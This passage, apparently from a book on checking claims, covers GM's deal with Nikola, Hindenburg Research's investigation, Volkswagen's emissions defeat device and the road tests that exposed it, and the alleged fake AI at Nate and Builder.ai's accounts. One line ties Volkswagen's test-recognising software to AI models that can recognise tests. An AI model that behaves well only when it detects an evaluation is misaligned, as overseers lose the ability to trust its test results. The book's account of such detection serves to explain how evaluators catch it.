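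People familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that GM had found its own batteries and fuel cells were better than Nikola's. They said GM went ahead because Nikola had a working truck, presumably one of the later prototypes, and could raise money on the stock market. If this is right, GM's technical review worked, because it established that some of Nikola's boasts were wrong, such as Milton's claim in July to have "the most advanced fuel cell" on the planet. GM had no duty to correct him. One of the people said Milton was so eager to get the Badger built that he accepted terms heavily favouring GM.

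GM also did not need Nikola's technology to be good, because GM was supplying the technology. According to Axios' *GM's eyes are wide open on Nikola partnership* (2020), GM put in no cash, Nikola would pay it $700 million to manufacture the Badger, and GM would keep 80% of the valuable emissions credits from selling it. If Nikola collapsed, GM's shares in it would be worthless, but GM had not paid cash for them. An analyst quoted in Morris's *Why GM may escape from Nikola's wreckage unharmed* (2020) thought the main risk was a "huge PR black eye".

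Bloomberg's *Ex-GM Executive Moonlights as Matchmaker in Deal With Startup Nikola* (2020) reported that GM went ahead after concluding that it had no financial downside. This is a reasonable basis for signing a contract, but it required GM to check only whether Nikola could hurt it. Many investors seem to have assumed that GM had confirmed Nikola's claims. Milton encouraged this assumption in the joint announcement (General Motors, 2020), where he listed "investor confidence" among the things Nikola would get from the deal.

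Walgreens, by contrast, stood to lose $140 million if Theranos's machine did not work. An endorsement from a partner with nothing at stake should carry less weight, however good its engineers are.

The terms of the deal were also evidence against Nikola, and some analysts noticed. In November 2019 Milton had announced a battery that would double the range of electric vehicles. A company with such a battery would have little reason to pay GM for an ordinary one. Nikola had announced the breakthrough after signing only a letter of intent to buy the battery's developer, ZapGo. Four months later it sued ZapGo for fraud, after finding the technology doubtful and learning that prosecutors had indicted ZapGo's president. Nikola later said that its battery work was with a university and had nothing to do with ZapGo.

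Girsky had introduced Nikola to Barra. He knew GM well and had done real work on Nikola, but he also had a large financial interest in its success. When the accusations came, a spokesperson told The Drive that "some of the world's most credible companies and investors" had vetted Nikola. Its formal reply listed Bosch, Hanwha, ValueAct, CNH Industrial, VectoIQ and GM. Nikola was inviting readers to rely on proxy due diligence, as Theranos's investors had. The six endorsements were not independent, because Girsky had cited Bosch's involvement as a strength and GM had heard about Nikola from Girsky.

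GM missed the planned closing date of 30 September. Either side could withdraw after 3 December, and at the end of November they announced a much smaller agreement. GM would mainly supply fuel cells, for cash, and would not take shares or build the Badger. Emmanuel Rosner, a Deutsche Bank analyst quoted in Fortune (2020), concluded that GM had spent months on further checks and was "not willing to take any risk on Nikola".

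A critic in InsideEVs' *Bloomberg Opinion Editor Thinks Mary Barra Owes Explanations On Nikola* asked why GM had made the first deal if it lacked confidence in Nikola, and why it had changed the deal if it had confidence. Most likely, GM was confident in the terms of the deal rather than in Nikola. By November, Nikola's shares had fallen by more than 74% from their June peak, so the stake was worth far less and the embarrassment had become a real drawback. The SEC later found that Nikola had also misled investors about the risks and benefits of a planned partnership with a "leading auto manufacturer", which its order did not name.

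### How Hindenburg Research got its evidence

Hindenburg Research had no access to Nikola's workshops. It spoke to former employees and business partners, which didn't require Nikola's permission, and obtained their emails, text messages, photographs and recorded calls. The claim about the film came from a former employee, who said in text messages that he had heard it from Nikola's chief engineer.

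That is second-hand evidence from somebody who may have had a grievance, so Hindenburg Research tested it. It found the stretch of road and sent an investigator, who put an SUV in neutral at the top of the hill. The car rolled 2.1 miles and reached 56 miles an hour. This showed that the trick was possible on that road, though not that Nikola had used it. The experiment supported the messages, and Nikola's failure to deny the story then removed most of the remaining doubt.

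Other checks were cheaper still:

- Milton had said in April 2019 that solar panels on the headquarters roof were producing power. Satellite pictures from that August and the following January showed no panels.
- He posted a film of a later truck supposedly reaching 60 miles an hour in under five seconds. A stopwatch gave more than ten, and the truck was already rolling when the film began.
- A sales engineer at Cascadia Motion, the maker of the inverter with tape over its label, confirmed by text message that anyone could buy that model.

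Nikola replied that it often covered suppliers' names on prototypes and had never claimed that the inverter in the film was its own. But in the same film, Milton listed inverters among the things Nikola designed in-house.

Perhaps the most useful warning for Girsky and GM was in court records. In 2012 the company sPower provisionally agreed to buy Milton's earlier business, dHybrid, which converted diesel trucks to run partly on natural gas. sPower withdrew a month later and alleged in a lawsuit that dHybrid had misstated its test results and its first customer's fuel savings. dHybrid disputed this. sPower's due diligence seems to have worked because the company could compare dHybrid's figures with data from trucks a customer was already driving.

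Worthington Industries was less fortunate when it bought Milton's next company in 2014. A former employee told Hindenburg Research in a recorded call that, before the sale, he had travelled around repairing faulty systems "so that they wouldn't find out about it". A buyer who inspected those trucks would have seen working equipment and would have needed the repair records to know how often the systems broke down.

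### What the short position means for the report's credibility

Hindenburg Research stated near the top of its report that it held a short position in Nikola, meaning it would profit if the share price fell and lose money if it rose. Hindenburg never disclosed the size of its position, according to FreightWaves' *Nikola rebuts short seller’s screed, share price rebounds (Update 2)*.

Nikola said this gave the firm a motive to manipulate the market, and Nikola was right about the motive. A short seller gains when the share price falls, whether or not its accusation is true, and may be able to take its profit before anyone finds out if it is. It also has a reason to leave out evidence that helps the company.

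One such omission concerns dHybrid's contract with the haulage company Swift. Hindenburg Research reported that Milton had told a possible investor the contract was worth more than $250 million, when the real figure was $16 million. Nikola pointed out that the contract also gave Swift an option on 11,700 more systems at $20,000 each, or $234 million, which brings the total to $250 million. Milton had treated the option as a signed order when Swift might never use it, but his figure had a basis, and a fair report would have mentioned the option. Bosch also complained that the report took an employee's words about a later truck out of context.

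Hindenburg Research's report was also slightly wrong about the film. It described Nikola as scouting a remote road for an elaborate deception, but according to the SEC, the shoot was for another company's commercial and Milton reused the footage. Despite these errors, the SEC's order supported the report's central accusations about the truck, hydrogen, in-house production and orders.

A reader should discount a short seller's adjectives and its guesses about motive, and should look for what it has left out. Evidence that the reader can check, such as a satellite picture or the gradient of a road, needs much less discounting. Hindenburg Research's financial interest may even have made its work better. GM would have gained little by proving that Milton had lied in 2016, whereas Hindenburg could make money only if it found something serious enough to lower Nikola's share price.

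Reporters had less effect with similar material. Bloomberg's June article described the unveiling accurately, but Milton's angry denial seems to have reassured investors. The September report had more documents and appeared when GM's announcement had drawn attention to the company. It also gave doubters an experiment that anyone with a car could repeat.

Short sellers can do this only when there are shares to borrow. Theranos was always private, so an investor who had worked out the truth could decline to buy but had no practical way to profit from knowing it. Nikola was also private until a merger in 2020, which exposed amateur investors to Milton's claims and gave professional sceptics a reason to investigate them.

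### The settlement, the conviction and the pardon

Milton resigned on 20 September 2020, ten days after the report, and Girsky replaced him as chairman. In the December 2021 settlement, Nikola agreed to pay $125 million, which the SEC put into a fund for investors who had lost money. In October 2022 a federal jury in New York convicted Milton of one count of securities fraud and two of wire fraud, and acquitted him of another count of securities fraud. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison in December 2023, but he remained free during his appeal.

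Nikola filed for bankruptcy in February 2025. By then it had sold some hydrogen trucks, so Girsky's experts had been right that engineers could build them, but the company had not found a way to make the business profitable.

President Trump pardoned Milton in late March 2025, before any appeals court had ruled on the evidence. The pardon spared him prison and the possibility of having to compensate shareholders. Trump suggested that prosecutors had pursued Milton for supporting Trump politically, but their motives have no bearing on whether the truck could drive.

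A presidential pardon forgives a federal offence. It is not a finding that the jury was wrong, and the president does not have to review the evidence before granting one. It does not prove guilt either. The Supreme Court remarked in 1915 that accepting a pardon carries a confession of guilt, but a federal appeals court held in 2021 that acceptance is not a legal confession. Milton's pardon also did not cancel the SEC's civil order against Nikola, a separate party. The pardon did not change the evidence about the truck, which includes Nikola's own statement in 2020 that it had decided not to spend the money needed to make the Nikola One drive.

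## Volkswagen's diesel cars and the official emissions test

Walgreens never had a Theranos machine that it could test freely, and GM signed a deal that did not depend on Nikola's technology. The American regulators who examined Volkswagen's diesel cars were in a much stronger position. They had the real cars, a standard test with a numerical limit, their own laboratories and the legal power to stop sales, but Volkswagen still deceived them for about seven years.

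Volkswagen's cars contained software that ran the emissions controls fully only when it recognised the official test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of these vehicles in the United States at about 590,000. On the road, those with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and damage lungs.

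### How a car got its certificate

A manufacturer could not sell a new model in the United States without a certificate from the EPA. California's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), issued separate approvals under rules at least as strict. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen and the Justice Department agreed on in 2017, the manufacturer submitted a written application with emissions test results for each model year and each group of similar vehicles. Manufacturers ran most of these tests themselves, and the EPA repeated some in its own laboratory.

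In the test, the car's driven wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds and instruments measured the exhaust. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the main pattern, which takes about 31 minutes, covers 17.8 kilometres and reaches 91 kilometres an hour. Fixing and publishing the pattern gives every manufacturer the same task and lets a second laboratory repeat the result, but it also means that an engineer designing a car knows years in advance exactly how the examiner will drive it.

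The application had to list every feature that sensed conditions such as temperature or speed and adjusted the emissions controls in response. Some of these features are legitimate, such as one that briefly reduces the controls to protect the engine from damage. American law calls a feature a "defeat device" if it makes the controls less effective in normal driving without such a justification. Volkswagen left its defeat device out of the applications and sent a signed statement that its emissions equipment posed no unreasonable risk to public health. Regulators measured the exhaust themselves but relied on Volkswagen's account of the software.

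Manufacturers and the EPA also put some cars back on the rollers after sale, once they had driven at least 50,000 miles. Manufacturers ran the main programme and the EPA tested a few dozen cars a year, but neither raised any concern about Volkswagen, according to Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*. A clean car and a Volkswagen would both pass the test almost every time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass was close to 1. Repeating the test on older cars could show that the equipment had not worn out, but it added almost no evidence about how the cars behaved on the road.

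### How the software worked

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market, where a much stricter NOx limit was about to apply. According to the Justice Department, supervisors realised that they could not design a car that met the limit and that enough Americans would buy. They had engineers write software to cheat on the test instead, borrowing the idea from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi.

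The software checked whether the car's recent behaviour matched the official test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's list of the software's inputs: steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. If these matched the test, the car ran its full emissions controls. Otherwise it switched to a mode that cleaned the exhaust much less.

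The laboratory correctly measured very little NOx from the car on the rollers. Nobody had swapped the car or altered the readings. The mistake was to assume that the car would emit as little when conditions no longer matched the test. The same assumption matters when evaluating AI models that can recognise tests.

Volkswagen's reasons for not leaving the full controls on differed between the two engsizes. In the 3.0-litre engines, which Audi developed, the controls worked by injecting a urea solution into the exhaust. Using less of it on the road allowed a smaller tank, more luggage space and longer intervals between services. In the 2.0-litre cars, the test mode put extra strain on the exhaust system, and Volkswagen had not designed the cars to run in that mode for long.

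That strain nearly exposed the software. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road. They used a document to explain this to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy it. The engineers then made the software better at recognising the test. Cars would start in road mode and switch to test mode only when they detected the test, partly by checking whether the steering wheel was being turned, because drivers do not steer on the test rollers. A supervisor approved the change in April 2013.

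Many people inside Volkswagen knew about the cheating. In May 2006, one engineer warned colleagues by email that Audi's function was "pure" cycle-beating and that they could not use it in that form. Others objected that autumn, and a supervisor told them to carry on and, in effect, not to get caught. The engineers' objections seem to have stayed inside the company for nine years, whereas junior employees at Theranos told regulators what they knew within months. The certification process gave regulators no routine reason to talk to Volkswagen's engineers.

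### The West Virginia study

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid for the tests that exposed the difference. Researchers in Europe had found that diesel cars on the road exceeded their NOx limits by an average of four to seven times. American limits were stricter, so the ICCT hoped that diesels sold there would show European lawmakers that low emissions were possible. It was not looking for fraud. The West Virginia University team gave this explanation in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The team had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received $69,387.

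The team had planned to work near its campus and in Florida, but moved to southern California to find suitable cars. The move brought the team close to CARB's laboratory, which tested two of the cars on rollers. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, later said that "serendipity played a major role".

The three cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW with a larger engine. The researchers rented the Jetta and the BMW and got the Passat from a private owner, so no manufacturer could choose or prepare them. The Jetta and the Passat had the same 2.0-litre engine but different emissions controls. The Jetta stored NOx in a trap and periodically broke it down, while the Passat and the BMW broke it down with urea.

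Each car carried portable equipment that measured the concentration of NOx in the exhaust and the rate at which exhaust left the pipe. Multiplying the two gives the mass of NOx emitted each second. Adding this up over a journey and dividing by the distance gives grams per kilometre, the unit the study used for the limit. The cars also carried bottles of calibration gas, and the team checked the gas analysers against known gases before and after each route.

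The team drove the cars in March, April and May 2013 on five routes between 21 and 70 kilometres long. They did not drive every car on every route. The figures below are the average emissions that Thompson and colleagues measured, divided by the limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Test | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official cycle on CARB's rollers | 0.5 times the limit | 0.4 | Not tested |
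| Los Angeles motorway | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Central Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Foothills and Mount Baldy | 35 | 16 | 10 |
| Central San Diego | 34 | 16 | Not tested |
| San Francisco | Not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

On one San Diego run, the Jetta emitted 40 times the limit. The Passat averaged six times the limit on a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, though it met the limit on some flat stretches with the cruise control on.

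The study's data can be used to check most of the innocent explanations for the high road emissions. The portable equipment could have been wrong, but when the team ran it alongside CARB's laboratory instruments on the official cycle, it measured 0.015 grams of NOx per kilometre for the Passat and the laboratory measured 0.018. The equipment and two people made the Jetta about 9% and the Passat about 11% heavier than the weight used in the official test, which can't explain a twentyfold excess. Diesel cars periodically burn soot out of a filter, but this at most doubled the Jetta's NOx on the affected runs. The official cycle includes a cold start, when emissions are highest, whereas every road test began with a warm engine, which should have lowered the road results.

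Hills are a more serious explanation, because the official cycle has none and even the BMW exceeded the limit tenfold on the way up to Mount Baldy. The city results are therefore more useful. The Los Angeles city route followed, with small changes, the streets that engineers had used to develop the official cycle. On those streets the Jetta emitted about 45 times as much NOx as it had on the rollers, and the Passat about 50 times as much. The BMW, which had the same type of emission control as the Passat, stayed fairly close to the limit in both cities. The team tested it in Los Angeles on a public holiday, when light traffic made the drive easier, but it did just as well on San Francisco's steep streets.

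Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anybody of cheating. They suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be saving urea so that owners could refill it less often. They considered the good laboratory results further evidence that the two Volkswagens were "operating as intended", not knowing that Volkswagen had programmed the cars to weaken their emissions controls outside the test. They also warned against generalising from three cars. Their caution was reasonable, because the study had shown that the two Volkswagens behaved differently on the road than in the laboratory, but not why.

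### Why driving on the road made the difference

Volkswagen's software detected the test by comparing a journey with the official cycle. This worked because the EPA had published the cycle and every laboratory followed it closely. The driver in Los Angeles followed much the same streets but had to stop for other cars, turn corners and change speed with the traffic. The journey had no fixed pattern for the software to recognise, so the cars ran as they did for their owners.

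The researchers only had to measure the same car in two settings, one of which the manufacturer could not predict. They did not need to understand the software. They never read its code, and might not have found the relevant part if they had. The comparison would have caught any trick that depended on the test rollers, including one nobody had thought of.

Road testing was also well within the regulators' ability. American rules already required it for heavy lorries, but not for cars. The EPA also knew that manufacturers might cheat in this way. Carder and colleagues note that the agency had sued Volkswagen in 1974 over defeat devices in some 1973 models, and that the company settled for $120,000. Road tests are less repeatable than laboratory tests, which is a fair reason not to pass or fail a car on them alone, but a weaker reason to omit them entirely. A difference as large as the Jetta's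 would be visible despite large variations in traffic and weather.

### Seventeen months of explanations

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and set up a task force to answer regulators' questions. According to the Justice Department, supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. That April, the task force gave one of those supervisors a presentation that included an estimate of the fines if regulators found out.

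CARB, working with the EPA, asked Volkswagen why its cars emitted so much more on the road. In October 2014 the company's staff blamed driving patterns and technical problems. These explanations were plausible because road emissions depend on how people drive, and the West Virginia team had also suggested technical causes.

In December Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall. It had told regulators and customers that a software update from around that time would improve the cars. The update also added the steering-wheel check, which made the defeat device more precise in the cars that owners brought in.

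CARB tested cars updated in the recall in May 2015 and found that they still emitted far too much NOx. It then varied the conditions on the rollers to look for the cause, but none of the technical problems Volkswagen had suggested explained the results. CARB's questions became more specific as it ruled out explanations. Grossman's analysts had also asked Theranos their questions in several forms, but they had no machine to check the answers on.

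CARB was less careful with the larger engines. In January 2015 it told Volkswagen that it would not approve the 2016 models with 3.0-litre engines until Audi confirmed that these cars did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely confirmed this in a presentation on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. Volkswagen, Audi's parent company, had by then been giving CARB unsatisfactory answers for months, so CARB should have asked for a road test instead of a confirmation.

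The regulators' strongest leverage was the threat not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models. Without certification, the company stood to lose a year's sales of those cars, and more explanations would not help unless they accounted for the measurements. On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script that still concealed the software, for use at a meeting with CARB the next day. At the meeting, an employee disobeyed instructions and explained that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road.

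At a meeting on 3 September, a supervisor formally admitted to CARB and the EPA that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device, but pretended he had only just learned of it. In the days before the meeting, employees had deleted documents after a company lawyer told them an order to preserve their files was coming. The EPA made the accusation public on 18 September.

The employee's honesty may only have made the admission come sooner. CARB had measurements that Volkswagen could not explain, and it was withholding approval the company needed. PFM had similar leverage over Theranos when Balwani discouraged it from calling Walgreens, but PFM invested anyway.

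### The penalties

In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims about the 2.0-litre cars, according to the EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*. That is roughly $30,000 for each of the nearly half a million cars, and much of the money went to buying them back or repairing them. A separate settlement covered about 83,000 vehicles with 3.0-litre engines.

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies covering the emissions fraud, false statements made when importing the cars and the destruction of documents. It also agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* also announced charges against six executives and employees and the appointment of an independent monitor to oversee the company.

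The cars were hard to repair. Regulators rejected Volkswagen's first recall plan in January 2016 and were still approving repairs in July 2018. They rejected one proposal, for Passats with manual gearboxes, outright. This supports the view that the engineers faced a real technical problem in 2006, although not selling the cars was also an option.

### How regulators changed the tests

The EPA wrote to every manufacturer a week after it made the accusation public. It said that, in addition to the standard tests, it might test any car using "driving cycles and conditions that may reasonably be expected" in normal use (EPA, 2015), but it did not say which driving patterns it would use. The extra tests would include driving on the road, according to *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (Daly and Krisher, 2015). CARB also told manufacturers that it would use enhanced tests on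 diesel cars.

This approach kept the published cycle for deciding whether a car met the limit and added unpredictable tests to detect cheating. A manufacturer can reasonably object to failing a test whose conditions it could not know in advance, but an unexplained difference between a car's results on the two kinds of test is a good reason for an investigation. Carder and colleagues suggested using "surprise" cycles or replacing the official cycle from time to time.

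Since September 2017, the European Union has required new types of car to pass a road test, with portable emissions equipment on board, before approval. A European Commission working group was already preparing such a test before the scandal (ICCT, 2014). The rules at first allowed a car to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, and later lowered this to 1.43 times. They also set ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer still knows roughly which conditions will count. A car that is clean only within those ranges could pass, but they cover much more ordinary driving than the old test did.

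Less than six weeks after the EPA's letter, the new American checks exposed a defeat device that Audi had concealed from CARB with a presentation in March. In early November, CARB told Volkswagen that tests using a new screening method had given evidence of the device in an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg, both with the 3.0-litre engine (CARB, 2015, *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations*). Volkswagen denied the same day that it had installed any forbidden software in these engines. Audi admitted to the EPA 17 days later that it had, and conceded further details in 2016.

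CARB already had good reason to suspect those engines, so this success is weak evidence of how well screening would work on a manufacturer nobody suspected. The Fiat Chrysler case is better evidence. In January 2017 the EPA accused the company of failing to disclose software in about 104,000 diesel vehicles, and said the agency's expanded testing had revealed the excess emissions. The West Virginia team also compared road and laboratory results for five of the company's vehicles, according to WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017). Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to a criminal charge in 2022.

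Finding some defeat devices does not show how many remain. ICCT (2020) still listed unidentified defeat devices among the unknowns about American cars and called for more measurements on real roads. Roadside sensors can supply some of these by measuring the exhaust of thousands of passing cars without needing their drivers' consent. In European cities, such sensors have recorded much lower NOx from diesels approved under the later road-test rules than from older ones. Some of that improvement comes from better equipment, but manufacturers had little reason to fit it when cars only had to pass a laboratory test.

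## Nate and the shopping app said to run on AI

The West Virginia team caught Volkswagen because its cars behaved differently on the road. Investors in Nate, a New York start-up whose app bought goods from online shops, could also try the real product, but the purchases went through whether software or a person made them. Prosecutors allege that call-centre workers made nearly all the purchases while Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI was making them.

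Federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger in April 2025 with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, and the SEC sued him in parallel. He pleaded not guilty that December, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Both cases were still at an early stage in June 2026, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due that September, and the court had scheduled a status conference for 5 November. The SEC's case had moved more slowly because the agency had to serve Saniger with the papers in Spain. The account of his conduct therefore comes from prosecutors and the SEC, whose allegations have not been tested at trial.

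### What Saniger told investors

Saniger founded Nate in 2018. A shopper who saw a pair of trainers online could open the app and tap "buy", and the app was supposed to choose the size, enter the payment and delivery details and confirm the order. According to the US Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Nate's one distinguishing feature was that its AI could do this on any shop's website.

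That was a demanding claim, because shops lay out their checkout pages differently and keep changing them. A simple "bot", a program written for particular websites, fails when a page changes. Saniger himself warned investors in a presentation that bots crashed every time a shop added a product or altered its design. In a later presentation, Nate said its neural networks, programs that learn from examples, could "transact on websites in the same way consumers do".

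Shoppers had little reason to care whether software or people placed their orders, but investors did. Software that can read any page could handle ten times as many orders for little more than the cost of extra computing, while a call centre would need roughly ten times as many workers.

In February 2020 an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger for Nate's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". In a reply quoted in the SEC's complaint, he put the success rate at 93% to 97%, and above 99% for Nate's target customers and the sites they used most. For the lower range, he counted only "the automation piece", excluded problems such as refused cards, and assumed that Nate's users fairly represented the entire world.

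The question was excellent, but the answer assumed users Nate did not have, so it did not describe the app "today". The fund invested $4 million five weeks later. It could have asked how many orders Nate had received the previous week and how many of them had involved a person. The written answer did little to protect the fund, although it later gave the SEC a precise statement to challenge.

The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders at the time. Another fund, which also invested $4 million, had heard that neural networks processed an order in ten seconds on average. Nate then raised about $34 million more in its 2021 Series A funding round. On 11 June, the month the round closed, an employee messaged Saniger to confirm that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Prosecutors call it "effectively zero percent". The SEC says that Nate raised more than $42 million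 in total and that Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares that June.

Prosecutors say that Saniger acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but that it was never able to complete purchases consistently. An investor who visited the office could have met data scientists working on a real model and learned very little about who was placing the orders.

### The workers and the dashboard

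Prosecutors say Saniger used hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre, whom Nate called "purchasing assistants". A second centre in Romania later supported them, according to Quinn Emanuel's review. Saniger had assured an investor that Nate was "not a bot, or a combo of bots", but in the autumn of 2021, as the holiday shopping season approached, he allegedly told his engineers to build bots as well.

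The SEC accepts that the bots, which were a form of automation, began to complete a significant share of orders. If an investor had asked in 2022 whether Nate had automated any purchases, Nate could therefore have truthfully said yes. To check the main claim, the investor would have had to ask what happened on a website that nobody had prepared the software for.

Nate had an internal dashboard that showed its automation rate. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to the dashboard, told employees to keep the rate secret and gave false reasons for the secrecy, including that the data was a "trade secret". A competitor might learn from the rate how far Nate's automation had progressed, but not how to copy its software.

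The SEC also alleges that Saniger forbade the automation engineers from telling other employees how the AI was progressing, so most of Nate's staff did not know. This would have weakened one of an investor's best checks, calling someone the company had not suggested. A former marketing manager might have repeated the false claim in good faith, so the investor needed to reach an automation engineer or one of the contractors.

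### The investors' own purchases

Before the first fund invested, Saniger arranged for one of the fund's employees to buy something through the app. The purchase appeared to succeed, and the SEC says it gave the employee the impression that the app worked as Saniger had described.

Saniger allegedly required engineers to stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later. An investor who tried the app at home as an independent check would therefore still have been watching, in effect, a demonstration.

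Grossman got a blood test in a Walgreens store without telling Theranos. A Nate investor could have done something similar by asking a friend to place an order from an email address Nate wouldn't recognize. That became easy only when Nate opened the app to the public in July 2020. The two funds that invested that spring had to test it while Nate still controlled who could use it.

A friend's order would have bypassed the VIP list, but it would still have gone to the call centre. It could have shown how long ordinary customers waited and how often their orders failed. If the trainers arrived on time, the friend would have learned that Nate could buy them, but not whether software or a person had made the purchase.

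### Why a working product was poor evidence

Suppose that Nate's AI, if it worked as claimed, would complete 95% of an investor's orders, and that human workers watching for those orders would complete 99%. The likelihood ratio for a successful purchase is 0.95 divided by 0.99, or about 0.96, so each success should make the investor slightly less confident that the AI works as claimed. Twenty successes in a row would cut the odds that the claim was true by more than half.

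A blind test would not have solved this problem. Even if an investor had picked an obscure shop and kept the item secret until the last moment, a person could easily have bought it. The test would have shown that the purchase was made, but Nate's investors also needed to know whether software or a person had made it.

People passed off human work as a machine's long before computers. The Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine built in 1770, toured for 84 years with a human player hidden inside, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*. Losing to it gave a player good evidence that something in the cabinet could play chess, but no evidence that it was a machine.

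Nate's investors had better places to look than the app. The table sets out what four kinds of record would probably have shown.

| Record | If AI completed about 95% of orders | If people completed nearly all of them | Innocent reasons for a suspicious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order logs | Software filled in the checkout page | Workers logged in and typed the details | An unusual day, such as one with a software fault |
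| Payroll and contractors' invoices | A small team for failed orders | Hundreds of workers, and more as orders grew | Workers doing other jobs, such as customer service |
| Response times | Seconds, at any hour | Minutes, and longer when many orders arrived together | Slow software or slow shop websites |
| Cost per order | Falling as orders grew | Roughly constant | Card fees and refunds, which also grow with orders |

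The logs are the most direct evidence, but Nate kept them and could have chosen which ones to show. An investor could have placed 30 orders through friends and asked for the complete log of each. Faking 30 detailed logs at short notice, with times that matched the shops' confirmation emails, would have been much harder than preparing a presentation.

Payroll is less direct evidence but easier to confirm from outside, because payments to a call centre appear on bank statements. It is more informative when compared with the number of orders. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 workers each completed ten orders an hour for eight hours, or 16,000 orders a day in total. If they were handling only the 3% to 7% of orders that the AI had failed to complete, Nate would have been receiving about 230,000 to 530,000 orders a day. If it was receiving far fewer, Nate would have had to explain what the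 workers were doing.

After a news report questioned Nate's use of AI in 2022, Saniger allegedly said that people handled only payment risks, the labelling and training work needed to improve the AI, and purchases in certain "edge cases". A log of what the workers did on an ordinary day could have disproved this, but a payroll alone could not, because real AI companies employ people for all of these tasks.

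Anyone using the app could have measured its response times without Nate's cooperation by comparing when they tapped "buy" with the time on the shop's confirmation email. The SEC says manual orders took much longer than the ten seconds Saniger claimed. Workers could rush an order for one investor on the VIP list, but probably not 50 orders placed by strangers within the same minute. A long wait would have contradicted the ten-second claim and justified asking for the logs, even though it would not have proved that people were doing the work.

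In June 2022, the technology news site The Information published a report claiming that Nate used human labour instead of AI, according to Fortune. Nate then failed to complete its next funding round and shut down in January 2023 without returning any money to shareholders. The charges came more than two years later, too late to help any investor decide whether to buy shares.

### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

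Builder.ai, a London company that sold app development, announced in May 2025 that it was insolvent. Within weeks, news sites and social media posts described it as a much larger version of Nate, in which 700 engineers in India had pretended to be an AI called Natasha. The evidence for that story is weak, though there is considerably stronger evidence of trouble in the company's accounts.

In March 2025, Builder.ai said it had cut its sales estimates for the second half of 2024 by about 25% and hired auditors to examine two years of accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed AI Firm Hires Auditors After Overstating Sales* (2025). The overstatement seems to have been much larger than that. Builder.ai had given lenders a sales forecast of $220 million for 2024 but later told them that sales had been about $50 million, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's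 *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025). The company also cut its 2023 sales figure from $180 million to about $45 million, according to DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report.

Some of the missing revenue may never have existed. According to Sun, Bergen and Purnell's *Builder.ai faked business with Indian firm VerSe to inflate sales, sources say*, Builder.ai and the Indian media company VerSe billed each other for similar amounts between 2021 and 2024, often without providing any services. Accountants call this "round-tripping", because money goes out and comes back as apparent sales. Builder.ai collected nearly $60 million from VerSe in this period. VerSe called the accusation "absolutely baseless and false", and Builder.ai and its founder, Sachin Dev Duggal,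 had previously denied any misreporting. American prosecutors have opened a criminal investigation, and in August 2025 FBI officers served a subpoena on a former chief financial officer, according to Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025).

An investor could have looked for unpaid invoices, since DealStreetAsia's summary mentions sales that had gone uncollected for very long periods. Round-tripping is harder to spot because the customer does pay, so the investor would have had to notice that Builder.ai was sending similar sums back to the customer.

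The *Financial Times* traced the claim about 700 engineers to a social media post by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record of reporting. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, repeated the claim, then interviewed former Builder.ai engineers, who said it was untrue. About 15 engineers had built a working code generator on top of GPT and Claude, OpenAI's and Anthropic's language models. Separately, the company used 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers to build customers' apps. Builder.ai had not always hidden these developers. Its 2021 marketing said that Natasha and a "network of geeks" would do the building.

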